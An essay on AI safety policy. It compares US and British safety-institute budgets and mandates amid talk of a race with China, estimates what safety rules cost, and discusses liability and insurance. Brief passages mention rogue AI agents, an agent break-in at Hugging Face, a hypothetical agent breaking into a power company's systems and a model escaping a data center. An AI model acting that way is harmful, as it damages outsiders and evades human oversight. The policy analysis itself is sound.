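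President Trump took office in January 2025 promising to win the AI race, and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety the same day. Congress still kept funding for the federal AI testing center at $10 million, which suggests that belief in a race does not lead directly to smaller safety budgets. However, inflation reduced what that money could buy, and the industry grew much faster than the center did.

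The center's instructions changed much more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the first change of name and told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had hidden behind national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The center would now also:

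- assess the state of international competition in AI and the use of foreign AI systems;
- look for backdoors and other hidden behavior in rivals' systems;
- represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad;
- help ensure that America dominates international AI standards.

The department's examples of demonstrable risks do not include loss of control. Several of the center's new duties fit the market-share framing better than the sprint framing, because foreign rules and technical standards affect sales more than they affect who builds AGI first. Because the center pays for these duties out of the same $10 million, safety work could shrink even if the budget stays flat.

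The evidence that this happened is mixed. Transformer cites two sources who said the center was still testing frontier models much as it had under President Biden. In July 2026 the center's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

The administration also proposed raising the center's budget for fiscal 2027 from $11 million, slightly more than FedScoop's figure, to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). NIST's total budget would fall by 28% from the year before, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. The request's stated purposes included spreading American AI abroad and securing "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Some of the money would pay for tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and for studying Chinese models.

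Talk of competition came with a proposal to spend more on testing, which Congress still had to approve. A government that wants to win needs to know how far ahead it is and whether its rival's systems have anything harmful hidden in them. This gives it reason to measure what AI can do, but less reason to publish bad news about its own country's products.

That may help explain why the center became less independent. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing assessments of models. By November the center had no permanent head, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to the White House, according to former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that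 three senior officials would move to the White House. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money, while others feared that officials would soften their findings to please the industry.

The center also had little influence when the government delayed models. In 2026 the administration blocked two of Anthropic's models and held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The center seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models only days before the ban, and Transformer found that presidential advisers and business leaders had far more influence over the outcome. These delays, and OpenAI's own pauses later that year, show that some waiting time remained as talk of a race grew. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* cited a growing number of stories about rushed tests, so testing times at companies may still have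 been getting shorter.

### Other explanations for the American record

Belief in a race is only one possible cause of these changes. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulation would have been consistent with this administration's views even if China had no AI industry.

General budget cuts could explain the dismissals of early 2025, which went far beyond AI, but not the 2027 budget request, in which the administration proposed expanding the center while shrinking the agency around it. The center also has trouble hiring. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told lawmakers that the experts it needs could easily earn more at private companies.

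Frightening incidents, by contrast, encouraged more spending on safety. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Jay Obernolte told Kratsios that the center would need closer to $100 million a year. The break-in strengthened a case he had already made in June, when he suggested the same amount.

Obernolte's bill provides only $20 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for the larger sum because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Transformer's sources instead blamed a House rule that stopped lawmakers from authorizing more than another committee's ceiling. If they are right, a procedural rule, not anyone's view of China, kept $80 million a year out of the bill.

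### Britain's larger institute

Britain saw the same incidents and used many of the same models, but it is much less likely to build AGI first. Its leading AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Britain also spends more on safety for its size, which fits the theory that expecting to win a race holds safety spending down.

Britain also took the word "safety" out of its institute's name, replacing it with "security" in February 2025, but the AI Security Institute still studies alignment and whether models could evade human control. A change of name is therefore weak evidence of a change in the work. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to cut the institute's funding by 9%, from £66 million to £60 million a year until 2030, which it considered enough to maintain current operations. The American budget was flat at the time.

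A year later the British government reversed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million. If the government spread this evenly over the three years to 2030, the budget would rise to £100 million a year.

The Treasury justified the package by arguing that Britain would gain the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats, and that better security would encourage adoption. This argument fits the diffusion framing. But belief in the benefits of adoption can't explain the timing of the package, because the government also wanted wider adoption in 2025, when it planned the cut.

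Incidents explain safety spending better than belief in an AI windfall does. Two days before Britain announced more funding to guard against AI risks, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

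Britain also gives up less by being careful. When its institute finds a dangerous flaw in Claude or ChatGPT, any delay sets back an American company. Britain's spending therefore doesn't show what a country would do if caution put its own lead at risk.

Britain's institute also depends on the companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the government can't compel them to share their models and that early access has been under threat. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British laboratory for biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits should help the laboratory, but they leave part of Britain's safety program relying on companies that another part is supposed to test.

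For now the British institute gets good access to AI models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for testing. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that the American center found. The institute's larger budget is one likely reason, though the American center may have found weaknesses that never became public.

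A similar test isn't possible for China. The evidence there covers rules, official warnings and precautions at a few companies. Without budget figures for several years, nobody can say whether safety spending rose or fell as the government's language changed.

### Whether safety costs enough to lose a race

These sums are tiny compared with the cost of building AI, and Alexander concludes that safety rules can hardly affect the race with China. He considers laws like California's SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act. They mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and report serious dangers to the government.

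He estimates the cost in stages:

1. A large company might spend $25 million to do the kind of testing that METR and Apollo do.
2. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost at least $25 billion, so the testing would add about 0.1%.
3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the true cost to about 1%.
4. The next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

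Alexander assumes that America has ten times as much computing power as China. If rules make training 2% more expensive, an American company can train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times. He equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, the rules would shorten America's lead by about three to six days.

Selling advanced chips to China would set the United States back much more than safety rules would. Alexander cites an estimate that the sales could reduce the American advantage to about twofold, which on the same scale is a loss of eight to 17 months. He therefore doubts the motives of people who oppose safety rules because of China but support chip exports, and he names David Sacks. The criticism works against anyone who thinks a few days could decide the race. But Sacks measured victory by market share, so he could consistently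 support both chip exports and fewer rules, as long as he didn't also claim that a slightly smaller lead in models would be a disaster.

The cost of training is probably the least reliable figure. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, $25 million is 2.5% of that. With the same tenfold allowance for staff and delay, the rules would add 25% to the cost, and America would lose five to ten weeks. That delay is still much smaller than the effect of the chip sales, but it is no longer trivial when Chinese models are only about seven months behind.

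Alexander's conclusion also applies only to modest rules. A company that holds back a finished model for six months might spend very little on the tests, but it loses six months, about 30 to 60 times the delay in his main estimate. He excludes such pauses because most people who want one want China to pause too. But Amodei asked for a long delay, and in Gan's model, requiring more safety spending achieved far less than limiting speed. The race is a poor argument against a law that makes companies publish their safety policies, but a better one against the measures that people worried about losing control of AI want most.

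Modest safety rules might help America stay ahead in AI. Security that keeps a dangerous model from escaping a data center also makes the model harder for foreign spies to steal, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander adds that governments tend to overreact after a disaster, so an industry that accepts small rules early may avoid much stricter ones later. He thinks halving the chance of a catastrophe in the near future would probably be worth a 1% increase in training costs.

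### When accidents hurt the developer

Competition can also make companies spend more on safety. If a chatbot leaks a hospital's records, the hospital may sue the developer and switch to a rival. The more rivals there are, the easier it is to switch. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* finds that this kind of market pressure adds to the fear of lawsuits when accidents arise from the product itself.

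The pressure is weaker when the victims are not customers. A bank might be happy with an AI agent that does its work quickly, even if the agent breaks into a power company's computers along the way. The power company can sue, but it can't punish the developer by taking its business elsewhere. Harm to outsiders can still change a company's behavior. OpenAI's safety work grew faster after the Hugging Face break-in, though in that case everyone knew whose agents were responsible.

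The threat of lawsuits gives companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would therefore refuse to pay $20 billion for a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would be worth five times that much to society. A developer that expected a government rescue would be willing to pay even less.

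Belief in an AI windfall can make a company more or less careful, depending on whether it expects to win. A company that expects to be worth $5 trillion has more to lose from a disaster than one that expects to be worth $1 trillion, so it has more reason to be careful. But a company that is falling behind is less likely to reach that value, so it has less to protect and may take more risks, like the laggards in the race models.

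*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* gives other reasons companies underspend on preventing catastrophes. Competitors can use the results of safety research that one company pays for. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of every developer, including careful ones, as the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident damaged the whole nuclear industry. Young industries also tend to attract founders who underestimate the risks.

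The paper's remedy is compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally from one specialized insurer that the leading developers would jointly own. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and would therefore want proof that the others were taking precautions. The insurer could charge careless companies more, refuse to cover them, or fund safety research that benefits all the developers. The author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

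Such an insurer would need enough money to pay for a disaster that could bankrupt a single developer. It could do little about the worst outcomes, since a company has no reason to insure against a catastrophe that would leave nobody to make a claim.
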